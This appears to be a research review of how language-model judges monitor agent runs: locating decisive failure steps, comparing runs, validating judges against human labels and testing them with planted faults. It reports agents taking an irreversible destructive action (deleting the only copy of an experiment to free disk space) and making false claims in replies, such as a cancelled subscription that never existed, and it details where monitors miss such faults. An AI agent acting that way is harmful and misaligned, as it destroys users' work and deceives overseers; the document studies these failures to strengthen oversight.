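Developers often want to know which step caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When dataset to test whether language-model judges can find that step. The dataset contains failed runs from 127 systems of agents that work together, and people labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step.

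Naagarajan and Streif compared published results with rules that always name the same position and never read the run:

| Part of Who&When | Runs | Best simple rule | Original study | Best later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-generated | 126 | 16% (first step) | 26% | 52% |
| Hand-crafted | 58 | 12% (last step) | 9% | 28% |

The original study's method for the hand-crafted runs did worse than always naming the last step. Later methods clearly beat the simple rules but still miss the labelled step in about half of the algorithm-generated runs.

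Newer models have not changed this result much. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on identifying the decisive step in the 126 algorithm-generated runs. GPT-5.5 did best at 45%, although its lead over the next three was within sampling error. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, tested separately, scored between 45% and 50% in repeated trials. The eleven judges saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, so some of their errors may come from missing evidence.

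Longer runs by single agents are harder to judge. Rahman and colleagues turned part of their collection into a benchmark called Traverse, with 1,423 runs and 44,341 steps. Of six judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best identified the exact step of the first mistake in 26.8% of the failed coding runs and 32.3% of the failed terminal runs. These rates are well above chance, which is about 3% for a 30-step run, but far below what people achieved. Two people labelling independently agreed on the step with a kappa of 0.73.

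A lack of suitable training may be part of the problem. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on their human labels. It located first mistakes better than the much larger judges, including in bioinformatics runs, a kind of task absent from its training data. But it may have learned the labellers' particular rules as well as a general skill.

AgentRx gives the judge more help by turning tool specifications and domain rules into checks that a program can run, and logging each violation with its evidence. Microsoft reports that, on 115 failed runs labelled by hand, it was 23.6% better than prompting alone at locating the failure. Without the starting accuracy, this gain can't be compared with the scores on Who&When or Traverse. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs, but its creators planted the failures.

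Some low scores reflect a disagreement about definitions. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents on τ-bench, where many runs fail because the agent gives up too early. They replayed 596 failed runs to look for an action that made the goal unreachable, and found one in only 11% of them. In the other runs no step was decisive, so by convention the label goes to the point where the agent gave up. In three of their sets of runs, always choosing the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time.

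Judges did worse than this rule because they tended to name an earlier step. In one of the three sets, Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, matched the labels 41% of the time. This rose to 85% once the prompt explained that the decisive step of such a failure is the point where the agent gives up, so the model's original errors came mainly from using a different definition of the decisive step, not from misreading the runs.

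### Whether the labelled step was the cause

Even a judge that matched the human labels perfectly would be of limited use for repairing agents if the labels themselves missed the cause. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested this by experiment. They took failed runs by a coding agent, rebuilt the state of the computer as it was after a given step, and let the same agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the agent's chance of success at that point:

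V(t) = probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from its state after step t

drop at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

An invented run shows how this works. V(0) is the agent's usual success rate on the task:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Drop | – | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.10 |

In a failed run, the drops always add up to the initial chance of success, here 0.60. Step 3 accounts for three quarters of the loss. If the first error message appeared at step 5, a judge might name that step, although the agent had almost no chance left by then.

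Shen and colleagues used an average of 331 continuations per run to estimate how the agent's chance of success changed during 47 failed runs. They also asked four judges, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3, to name the first mistake. Only 7 of the judges' 162 labels marked the step with the largest drop in the estimated chance of success. At 66% of the labelled steps, the estimate did not fall at all. Another 43 labels came after the agent already had almost no chance of success.

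The judges also disagreed with each other. GPT-5.5 and o3, the most similar pair apart from the two near-identical GPT-6 models, named the same step in 21 of 57 runs. The two GPT-6 models reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. Some of these reports may be right, since an agent can make a mistake and then correct it, but a human labeller reported a mistake in only one of the ten.

That labeller, who had a background in software engineering, was not much better at finding the largest drop. The labeller marked a mistake in 23 of 30 failed runs, and two of these labels fell on the largest drop. Of ten steps that Shen and colleagues tested by restarting the agent, five showed no drop. Agreement with first-mistake labels therefore doesn't reliably show whether a judge can find causes.

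A labelled step can be a real mistake without causing a drop in V, which measures this particular agent's chance of success. If the agent nearly always makes the same mistake on a task, V is already low before that step. V also won't fall much if the agent usually repairs the mistake. The measurements are noisy too. Shen and colleagues used at least 16 continuations on each side of a labelled step, which is too few to detect a small drop reliably, and the 47 runs come from only 21 tasks. But a big drop would usually have shown up, and only 4 of the 95 different steps they tested had a drop of 0.2 or more.

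Shen and colleagues also estimated how restarting the agent at different points would affect its success rate. Restarting at the point their measurements suggested raised the expected rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a judge had labeled as the first mistake lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points. A judge's account of a first mistake may still help a developer who is reading through a run, but an automatic system should not treat that mistake as the cause of the failure.

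### Choosing the better of two runs

A judge that can't pinpoint where a run went wrong might still recognize which of two runs is better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, test this with Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of runs that attempt the same task with the same tools. The pairs cover planning, recovery from errors, tasks for which the tools are useless or missing, and harmful requests. Many of the worse runs differ from a good one in a single respect, such as ignoring a change in the user's request.

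The best of 21 evaluators, Qwen-Plus, chose the better run 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5 averaged 69%, but its results ranged from 46% on the hardest planning tasks to 85% on harmful requests. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

A panel of three language models supplied the correct answers, so the test partly measures whether one model agrees with others. Wang, Hu and colleagues also had two people compare the runs in 291 of the pairs. The two people agreed well with each other (kappa of 0.71 to 0.86, depending on the kind of task). Their agreement shows that the question has a fairly clear answer, but it doesn't show how often the panel chose the same run as they did.

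The judges made some recurring errors. They rewarded agents for calling tools that the task didn't need and for retrying after an error, even when the agent repeated exactly the same failed call. When the user changed the request midway, weaker judges preferred the run that carried out the original plan well.

Accuracy also fell sharply when the two runs together exceeded 32,000 tokens, to below chance for several judges. Few pairs can be that long, because runs average about 6,500 tokens even in the category with the longest runs. The size of the decline is therefore uncertain, though judges on Traverse were also less accurate on longer runs.

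### Unsafe conduct

Plan-RewardBench includes a small test of whether judges recognize unsafe conduct when an agent receives a harmful request. An agent behaves unsafely if it complies with the request, misuses a tool, reveals information that would help someone do harm, or refuses only after making progress towards the harm. People agreed more on the pairs in this test than on those in the rest of the benchmark, with a kappa of 0.86.

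Judges varied more here than on any other kind of task. The general-purpose language models scored from 41% to 85%. Six models trained to give each run a single score were close to chance, at 49% to 59%. There are only 51 pairs, so even GPT-5's 85% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

Judges often rated an agent that said it lacked the tools to help above one that refused because the request was harmful. This is a serious mistake, because the first agent might comply once it had the tools. Judges also tended to overlook a violation at the end of a long run if the agent had been helpful and harmless until then. A judge that assesses the run as a whole can let many good steps outweigh one dangerous step, so a safety verdict should depend on the worst thing the agent did.

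An agent can also cause harm when the user's request is harmless. Rahman and colleagues looked for such harm in all their runs, including those that had passed their benchmark's checks. In one run that counted as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The researchers used a keyword search to find candidates. Language-model judges then read the whole run and recorded whether each action was necessary and reversible, and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk.

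Language-model judges reported 65 unsafe actions, none of which the task required. Three quarters were irreversible, and a search for fixed text patterns missed 77% of them. These results suggest that reading the whole run reveals harm that simple filters miss. But the verdicts weren't checked against human labels, so they don't show how many unsafe actions the judges missed or how many harmless ones they flagged.

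The two judges in this audit also disagreed more about unsafe actions than about anything else they assessed, so Rahman and colleagues report the frequency of unsafe actions as a range. One would expect this disagreement from the results on steps. A judge can see in the record that an agent deleted a directory. To decide whether the deletion was unsafe, it also has to work out whether the agent could have freed up space another way and whether the files could be recovered, and the record may not show either.

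## What a reported agreement figure is worth

Benchmark papers that rely on a judge often include a small test in which people grade a sample of runs and the researchers report how often the judge agrees with them. The reported agreement is usually high. One recent paper reports a kappa of 0.94. By comparison, the Universal Verifier reached 0.64 and 0.58 on Microsoft's two CUAVerifierBench sets, and the older judges stayed below 0.45. Some new benchmarks probably do have better judges, but their tests also differ from independent ones in ways that raise the figure even when no one has made a mistake.

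### Validation samples in benchmark papers

Four benchmarks from 2026 show the range. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives phone agents vague requests such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent has to infer the restaurant from the user's history and ask about the time and the party size. *iPrefBench* uses the simulated iPhone from *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026), whose own tasks include matching a food order to its bank charge. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 842 professional tasks built from "skills", written instructions for a particular kind of work. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends *ToolSandbox* to tasks in which the user sends the agent pictures.

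| Benchmark | Sample | Human graders | What they graded | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPrefBench, Ning and colleagues | 100 runs | Two, with 50 different runs each | Each rubric criterion and each question the agent asked | 97% of runs, kappa 0.94 |
| SkillForgeBench, Li and colleagues | 941 decisions on 50 tasks, all by one agent | One set of human judgments | Each rubric criterion | 96% of decisions, kappa 0.90 to 0.91 |
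| iOSWorld, Jang and colleagues | 128 runs, all by one agent | Four, with 26 to 47 different runs each | Each rubric criterion and overall success | 89% of runs, kappa 0.77 |
| MM-ToolSandBox, Ma and colleagues | 100 runs | Three, all grading the same runs | Success or failure of the run | 86% of runs, kappa 0.71 |

The SkillForgeBench figure concerns single criteria and the others concern whole runs. On single criteria, kappa was 0.89 for iPrefBench and 0.69 for iOSWorld.

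The test with the lowest agreement figure is also the most informative. Only Ma and colleagues had several people grade the same runs, so only their test can show whether the judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. Their experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.78, somewhat higher than the judge's agreement with the expert majority. For iPrefBench, no one knows whether two people would have agreed with each other at 0.94. The iPrefBench sample is also small. The judge and the annotators disagreed on three of 100 runs, which is compatible with a long-run agreement rate of about 92% to 99%.

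The older *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) has agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. It also tested judges against human grades on a small separate benchmark, where the best judge, running on o3-mini, had an F1 of 0.83. That figure can't be compared directly with the kappas above, because F1 depends heavily on how common successes are. In iOSWorld, for example, the judge had a higher F1 on single criteria than on whole runs (0.90 against 0.86) but a lower kappa (0.69 against 0.77).

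### Easier questions for the judge

Many of these judges answer easier questions than a judge that gets only the task and the trajectory. In one iPrefBench task, the user says that a friend paid for both their tickets to a show and tells the agent to send the friend the user's share. The agent has to find out who the friend is and how much to send. The judge's prompt includes these hidden details, Theo Nguyen and 85 dollars, so the judge only has to check whether the agent sent that amount to that person.

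The judge also receives the user's true profile and the date of the run. Its instructions are to apply each criterion as literally worded, even when the request seems to demand more. Before the benchmark was final, eight reviewers revised the tasks and two others carried them out in the simulator to check the rubrics. This is good benchmark design, and it makes the scores more trustworthy. But the 0.94 measures the judge's agreement when it has an answer key, which a company using the same model to monitor a deployed assistant would not have.

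iOSWorld offers a rough comparison, since it uses nearly the same simulated phone. Its judge receives a rubric but no user profile, and its kappa was 0.77. The missing information may explain part of the gap, but the two judges also run on different models (GPT-5.4 Mini for iOSWorld and Claude Sonnet 5 for iPrefBench) and graded different tasks.

Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, split the judge's work into even smaller questions. They convert existing benchmarks into "grading notes", each describing one thing that should happen, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". The judge checks each note separately several times, and they take the majority verdict. They report high agreement between this judge and a human rater.

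That agreement covers only what the notes describe. When Chong and colleagues converted *ToolSandbox*, they kept its milestones but left out its minefields, which mark forbidden actions. Agreement on the remaining notes is therefore no evidence that the judge would notice such an action. Chong and colleagues also acknowledge that the judge can't verify a database change that the trajectory doesn't show, and a person grading from the same record can't either.

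Strict scoring of whole runs can raise agreement further. An iPrefBench rubric has about five criteria, so the 100 graded runs contain roughly 500. The judge and the annotators disagreed on 4.3% of criteria, or about 21, but on only three whole runs. A run fails if the agent misses any criterion, so a dispute over one criterion doesn't change the result when the agent has clearly missed another. The seven agents in the benchmark failed between 52% and 74% of tasks. As agents improve, the results of more runs will depend on a single doubtful criterion, and agreement on whole runs may fall even if the judge stays the same.

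### Shared rules and a single agent

People and judges also agree more when they apply the same rules. In iOSWorld, annotators graded the same list of criteria as the judge. In SkillForgeBench, two experts had already split complex criteria into single checks with explicit conditions for passing and failing. These studies test whether the judge applies a rubric as a person would, not whether the rubric captures what the user wanted. If a rubric for buying a red blanket doesn't mention other items, a person and a judge who both follow it will pass an order that also contains curtains.

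The SkillForgeBench sample has another limit, because every graded run came from Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of the eight agents tested. A weaker agent may fail in ways that are harder or easier to recognize. The main iOSWorld sample has the same limit, with 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, but Jang and colleagues went on to collect labels for two other agents:

| Agent | Runs | Agreement | Kappa |
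|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 128 | 89% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32 | 81% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32 | 75% | 0.49 |

The judge disagreed with people on 14 of the 128 original runs and on 14 of the 64 new ones, so the rate of disagreement doubled. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. Jang and colleagues attribute the lower agreement figures partly to the smaller samples, but a small sample makes an estimate less precise without making it systematically lower.

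Their other explanation is more plausible. The annotators of the original runs had calibrated their grading with one another, and the new runs had no such step. If that explains the drop, then the 0.77 was partly due to the annotators' shared standard, and the judge would agree less well with people who had not calibrated their grading.

### Errors that a single figure conceals

A judge can also be too strict despite a high agreement figure. Ma and colleagues' judge passed 34 of the 100 runs, while a majority of their experts passed 44. Only two of the judge's passes were wrong, so it must have failed 12 of the 44 successes. Its precision was therefore 94% and its recall 73%. Ma and colleagues chose this judge, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, over two others partly because it was the most conservative. They advise readers to treat the published success rates as lower bounds.

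That advice assumes that the judge is strict with every agent and every kind of task. In iOSWorld, the direction changed with the task:

| Kind of task | Runs | Failures the judge passed | Successes the judge failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One app | 26 | 3 | 0 |
| Several apps | 58 | 0 | 5 |
| Memory of the user's habits | 44 | 3 | 3 |

The judge overstated the success rate on single-app tasks by about 12 percentage points and understated it on multi-app tasks by about 9. These errors nearly cancel out across the whole sample, but they made the gap between the two kinds of task about 20 points larger than it was in the human judgments. With so few errors, another sample might show a different pattern, but the example shows why a benchmark that compares kinds of tasks should validate its judge on each kind.

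Jang and colleagues also give inconsistent figures for whether the judge is lenient or strict overall. In one of their tables, people passed 35.2% of the Opus runs and the judge passed 39.1%, which would make the judge lenient. Their counts of individual errors imply that people passed 40.6%, which would make it very slightly strict. The second figure is probably right, since it reproduces the published kappa and F1.

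### Repeatable verdicts and agreement between judges

Papers often support a judge by showing that it gives the same verdicts when run again or that another model agrees with it. Li and colleagues ran their judge, GPT-5.5, twice on the 50 sampled tasks. The two runs disagreed with each other on 3.3% of decisions. One run disagreed with the human judgments on 3.6% of decisions and the other on 3.4%. The judge agreed with the human judgments about as often as it agreed with itself, which is a strong result for that agent and rubric.

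A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then judged the same runs. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8 with access to the skill. The strict score is the share of tasks on which the agent met every criterion for the finished work.

| Grader | Average share of criteria met | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, first run | 82.2% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.0% | 30% |
| Human | – | 54% |

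The two judges differed by four points in the share of criteria met but by 22 points in the strict score, because one failed criterion is enough to fail a task. Li and colleagues conclude that their rubrics are robust, since both judges ranked the three agents they compared in the same order. This supports the ranking but not the scores. Without the human grades, a reader could not tell from the two judges whether the agent completed half of the tasks or fewer than a third.

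GPT-5.5 drafted the tasks and the rubrics it later applied as judge, which may have given it an advantage in interpreting ambiguous criteria as intended. Li and colleagues excluded GPT models from the agents they tested because the tasks might be unusually familiar to those models, but they kept GPT-5.5 as the judge.

Ma and colleagues' judge shows why repeating a judge's evaluations can't replace human labels. Its results had a standard deviation below 1.3% across repeated evaluations of the same trajectories, yet it passed 10 fewer runs per 100 than their experts did. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman and colleagues) and *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen and colleagues) found the same combination of consistent verdicts and systematic error in language-model judges generally.

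Agreement between different judges is somewhat better evidence, but models can share mistakes. Jang and colleagues compared six judges on their 128 runs. Excluding GPT-5.4, kappa was 0.74 to 0.90 between any two judges, but 0.67 to 0.79 between judges and people. Validating one of these judges against another would usually overstate its agreement with people.

GPT-5.4 had the lowest agreement with people, at 0.51, although it is a larger version of the published judge, GPT-5.4 Mini. It wrongly passed one run and wrongly failed 27, so it rejected about half of the successful runs. A validation result therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested, and researchers who switch to a newer or larger model need to validate the new judge.

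### Labels that changed after people saw the verdict

All these comparisons treat the human label as correct. Rosset and colleagues tested this assumption when they built the second set of CUAVerifierBench. People first labelled each run without seeing the Universal Verifier's output. After seeing its verdict and reasoning, they could revise their labels, and they changed 16.6% of the outcome labels.

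The revisions mostly brought the human labels closer to the verifier's verdicts. The verifier's kappa was 0.39 against the blind labels from the first stage and 0.58 against the informed labels from the second. Its verdicts were the same in both comparisons, so it looks mediocre or fairly good depending on when the researchers recorded the human labels.

One explanation is that the labellers corrected their own oversights. A web run can contain dozens of screenshots, and the verifier's output identifies the ones that matter. If an agent reports the wrong figure from a paper, as in the image-captioning run described earlier, a tired labeller could easily miss the error but confirm it in seconds once it is pointed out. If this explanation is right, the informed labels are better and 0.58 is the fairer figure.

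The other reading is that the verifier anchored the labellers' judgments. Its explanations are detailed and confidently worded, and accepting one is less work than going through the run again. Labellers may also defer to the verifier on questions of judgment, such as whether a small deviation from the request matters. The informed labels would then partly repeat the verifier's verdicts, and agreement with them would be a poor test of the verifier.

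An invented example shows that the share of changed labels can't decide between the two. Suppose a person and a verifier each misjudge 20 of 100 runs, independently of each other. Both are right on 64 runs, only the person is wrong on 16, only the verifier is wrong on 16, and both are wrong on 4. Then the person sees the verifier's reasoning:

| What the person does | Labels changed | Agreement with the verifier | Labels that are correct |
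|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every label | 0 | 68% | 80% |
| Corrects all 16 of their own mistakes | 16 | 84% | 96% |
| Corrects 8 mistakes and wrongly gives way on 8 other runs | 16 | 84% | 80% |

In the last two rows, the person changes the same number of labels and agreement rises by the same amount, but the labels improve greatly in one case and not at all in the other. The verifier's true accuracy is 80% throughout, so agreement with the blind labels understates it and agreement with the informed labels overstates it. Even in the favorable case, the four runs that the person and the verifier both got wrong count as agreement, because the person has no reason to recheck labels that match the verifier's.

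Both things probably happened in CUAVerifierBench. Researchers could estimate how much of each there was by having new labellers grade the changed runs without knowing about the dispute, or by showing people some deliberately wrong verdicts with plausible reasoning and counting how many they accept. Until then, the two kappas are best read as a range. Rosset and colleagues deserve credit for collecting both, since a study that shows people a model's labels from the start, as *AgentProcessBench* did, can't report agreement with blind labels.

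### Disputed success labels

Rosset and colleagues also checked labels that other people had produced. One of their experts rejected 8 of 30 success labels in *AgentRewardBench*. If the expert was right, a perfect judge would also fail those 8 runs, and its recall measured against the original labels would be only 73% on this sample.

Here too, some rejections look like plain corrections, such as rejecting the run in which the agent opened a product with the wrong kind of screenshot. Others may come from a stricter idea of success. The expert worked with the team that built the Universal Verifier, and that team had its own detailed rules about which deviations matter.

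The review is enough to show that the labels contain errors, but it can't be used to correct a judge's published precision or recall. It relied on one person, and that person's disagreement with an original label doesn't establish which is right. It covered only runs labeled as successes, so it could find labels that were too lenient but not labels that were too strict. And even if the 30 runs were a random sample, the share of success labels that this expert would reject could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%.

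### Tasks with more than one defensible rating

A judge and an annotator can disagree without either being wrong. In one iOSWorld task, the user asks for "a full picture of my finances". One person might accept a summary that leaves out a small pending payment request, while another might fail it. Consistent with this, the judge and the annotators in iOSWorld disagreed on about 15% of criteria about the content of a report or an answer, but never about whether the agent had tapped or selected something.

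The figures for individual annotators suggest the same. The annotator who agreed least with the judge on whole runs (kappa 0.64) agreed with it most on single criteria (0.72). Jang and colleagues infer that the disputes were about borderline runs, in which the agent had met most of the criteria but not all. The judge and the annotators agreed on what the agent had done in these runs but differed on whether it counted as success.

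Raters sometimes find several answers reasonable, a problem that Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most studies still make raters choose one answer. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for every rating they consider defensible. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine models, the usual single-choice method sometimes selected a judge that performed as much as 31% worse than the one their method selected. The experiments did not include agent runs, but the mechanism would work the same way there.

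Suppose 80 of 100 runs have a clear outcome and the other 20 could reasonably pass or fail. Human raters have to choose one or the other, and they fail all 20. Judge A also fails all 20 but makes 10 mistakes on the clear runs. Judge B passes all 20 and makes 2 mistakes on the clear runs.

| How the study scores the judges | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Against the single label people chose | 90% | 78% |
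| Accepting either verdict on the 20 unclear runs | 90% | 98% |
| On the 80 clear runs only | 87.5% | 97.5% |

The usual method selects Judge A because its verdicts on unclear runs happen to match the raters' usual choice, although it makes five times as many real mistakes. Accepting either verdict on those runs corrects this, but it also gives every judge 20 automatic agreements. When a study counts ambiguous cases as agreement, its figure rises with the number of cases that annotators mark as ambiguous. Measuring agreement only on the clear runs avoids both problems, provided the annotators decide which runs are unclear before they see the judge's verdicts.

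Even if both judges graded every clear run correctly, the benchmark's success rate would still depend on how they graded the unclear ones. Judge B passes 20 unclear runs that Judge A fails, and those runs alone would make the success rate 20 points higher under Judge B. More labels can't settle which rate is right. The benchmark's designers have to decide, for example, whether a summary with one missing item counts as a success, and write that rule into the instructions for both the annotators and the judge.

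## Experiments with planted faults and known answers

Human labels can be wrong or open to dispute. Experimenters can test a judge without them by putting a known error into a correct run, showing the judge both versions, and checking whether the error changes the verdict. Software engineers have tested their tests this way for half a century and call it mutation testing. Researchers can also write tasks whose correct tool calls they already know, score each attempt with code, and compare the judge's scores with the code's. Both methods let researchers change one thing at a time, such as whether the judge sees the agent's steps, while the run and its label stay the same.

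### Six faults in a refund agent's runs

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk that handles refund requests. The agent has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and check that the order is eligible. It then either refunds exactly the authorized amount or, if no refund is due, escalates the case, and finally replies to the customer. A fixed script does all this correctly. To plant a fault, a program edits the script's list of calls at one step and runs the new list from the start, so every response in the record comes from the simulated system.

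The set contains 100 clean runs and 50 runs with each of six faults. The outcome in this table is the refund or escalation, without the wording of the reply:

| Planted fault | Is the outcome still right? | Does the final reply change? |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Yes | No |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | Yes | No |
| Refunds the full price without checking eligibility | In half of the runs | No |
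| Checks eligibility but refunds too much | No | No |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | No | Yes |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | Yes |

The first judge ran on Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, and saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, it received the same text as for the clean run, so it could not tell the two apart. Yet it flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the fault. Measured by recall, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags, it would seem to detect many of these faults.

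The judge flagged certain kinds of reply more often than others, whether or not the run contained a fault. It flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs, including 13 of the 17 in which the agent correctly gave a full refund. It flagged none of the 50 in which the agent escalated because the refund period had ended, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. The judge's recall was highest for faults that can occur only when a refund is due, such as refunding too much. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, although the judge's input had not changed.

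### Subtracting the flags on clean runs

Mohammadi's remedy is to pair each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

A judge scores 1 if it flags every faulty run and no clean ones, and 0 if it flags every run, even though its recall is then 100%.

The next table applies this to the judge that saw only the reply. Recall covers all the faulty runs, while the pairs cover only those whose clean originals were also in the test set. "Net flags" is the number of faulty runs flagged minus the number of originals flagged.

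| Faults | Recall | Pairs | Net flags | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome broken, reply changed | 100% | 50 | 33 | +0.66 |
| Outcome broken, reply unchanged | 73% | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| **All faults that broke the outcome** | **84%** | **84** | **33** | **+0.39** |
| Outcome intact, reply changed | 50% | 50 | 8 | +0.16 |
| Outcome intact, reply unchanged | 43% | 117 | 0 | 0 |
| **All faults that left the outcome intact** | **45%** | **167** | **8** | **+0.05** |

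The first row covers the 50 runs in which the agent stopped early. The judge flagged all of them but also 17 of their clean originals, a difference of 33. The 34 pairs with identical replies add nothing to that difference, so the result for all faults that broke the outcome is 33/84, or 39 percentage points. For the invented promises, the judge flagged 25 runs and 17 originals, a difference of 8, so the result for all faults that left the outcome intact is 8/167, or about 5 percentage points.

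The paired figures show that this judge can detect early stops to some degree, invented promises slightly, and nothing else. A developer who saw only the recall figures would instead conclude that it catches most of the serious faults and almost half of the hidden ones.

Results for another judge in the study show how misleading recall can be. Llama 3.1 8B was given every step and flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall was 99%, but its paired discrimination was slightly below zero. Its F1 was also fairly high, at 0.85, because three quarters of the runs were faulty.

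### Seeing the steps and checking them

When Mohammadi showed the Qwen model the whole run and told it to check each step, it flagged all 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. With only 100 clean runs, however, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of an agent's runs were faulty, about 40% of the judge's flags could then be wrong.

The same judge flagged only 9 of the 50 invented promises in the agent's replies. Eight of those 9 were the same sentence, which offered the customer a voucher as an apology. The judge flagged the other three invented sentences only once in 42 runs. In one case, it approved all six steps and passed a reply in which the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appears in the record. A developer can't assume that a judge with access to the whole run will check the agent's final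 claims against the record.

The two Qwen judges differed both in what they saw and in what they had to do. Mohammadi therefore tested all four combinations. For the faults that leave the reply unchanged, paired discrimination was:

| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the request and reply | 0 | About 0 |
| Sees every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

No instruction helped a judge that could not see the agent's steps. When the judge could see them, its instruction affected how well it caught the subtler faults. A judge that saw every step but was told to judge the reply still flagged all 100 improper refunds, but only 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product's policy and 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice and never read the policy.

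### Evidence and capability

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used the same paired design on agents that work with hospital records. The 416 planted faults include acting on the wrong patient, ordering ten times the right dose and skipping a required laboratory check. Six open models judged each run with different amounts of evidence. These are their average results when told to check each step:

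| What the judge sees | Paired discrimination, answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, answer changed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's tool calls | +0.46 | +0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | +0.81 | +0.68 | 7% |

A judge can tell from the tool calls alone that a laboratory check is missing. To detect a misreported test result, it also needs the system's response to compare with the reported value. However, Ghafouri found that an agent's stated reasoning can sway a judge into accepting errors, as did Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*.

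Even with the full record, a majority of the six judges flagged only 35% of misreported values, while the benchmark's own grading code caught them all. But the judges flagged 95% of skipped laboratory checks, and the code flagged none. Ghafouri also read 40 of the judges' explanations for passing a run. In nine, the judge had noticed that the reported value contradicted the record but still called the run safe, so more evidence could not have prevented those errors.

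All six judges scored close to zero when they saw only the final answer and between 0.67 and 0.81 when they saw the full record, so differences between models appeared only when the material contained something to detect. Medical training did not help, as MedGemma 27B did worse than its general-purpose counterpart, Gemma 3 27B, and missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested whether a judge's access to evidence matters more than its capability, using written answers rather than agent runs. Three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether 1,100 claims were true to a source document. Their balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without the document, not far above chance, and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the highest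 score without the document was still 18.8 points below the lowest score with it.

This is strong evidence that using a better model doesn't make up for information the judge isn't given. It is weaker evidence that capability matters little in general, because all three judges were fairly capable and their scores differed by only about two points. Mohammadi's Llama judge was given every step and still could not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones.

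Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, found that even frontier models differ widely in how well they locate the source of a failure. In their simulated workflows, one component chooses the wrong record early on, later components faithfully update that record, and a final check reports the failure. Five models had to name the step where the fault began. With the full trace, the weakest was right 33.8% of the time and the strongest 97.2%. When Zhu and Pu reduced the traces to the fields that two common logging standards cover, the models still detected almost every failure, but none found the origin in more than 0.5% of cases, because the reduced traces omitted the agent's choice of record.

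Frontier models can also miss faults that are visible in the material they judge. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) describes a test with 472 pairs, each consisting of a research agent's run or report and an edited version of it. A language model made each edit in one place to introduce a fault, such as a misread tool response, and two people confirmed the fault. Fourteen judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored the original and the edited version separately. A judge was correct if it gave the original a higher score. The best accuracy was 46% for faults in reasoning, 55% for faults in tool use and 48% for faults in the final report.

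Ties counted as mistakes, so these judges were not necessarily worse than a coin toss. A judge that gave every run the same score would get 0%. Qwen3-32B got 0% on the 140 reasoning faults, which suggests that it gave both versions the same score almost every time. A low result could mean that the judge missed the fault, or that it detected the fault but treated it as too minor to lower the score. Either way, these scores would often not help a developer choose between two runs.

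### Tasks with known tool calls

Planted faults test whether a judge notices a particular error. *AgentJudgeBench*, by Verma and colleagues, instead uses errors that models made themselves on synthetic tasks with known answers. The benchmark has 3,808 tasks from 15 business domains. Each offers 8 to 19 tools, and the correct solution uses two to five of them. A language model rewrote each request at three levels of difficulty, making it vaguer each time without changing the correct tool calls. Five models then planned the calls for each request. The plans were never run, so the judges saw no tool responses.

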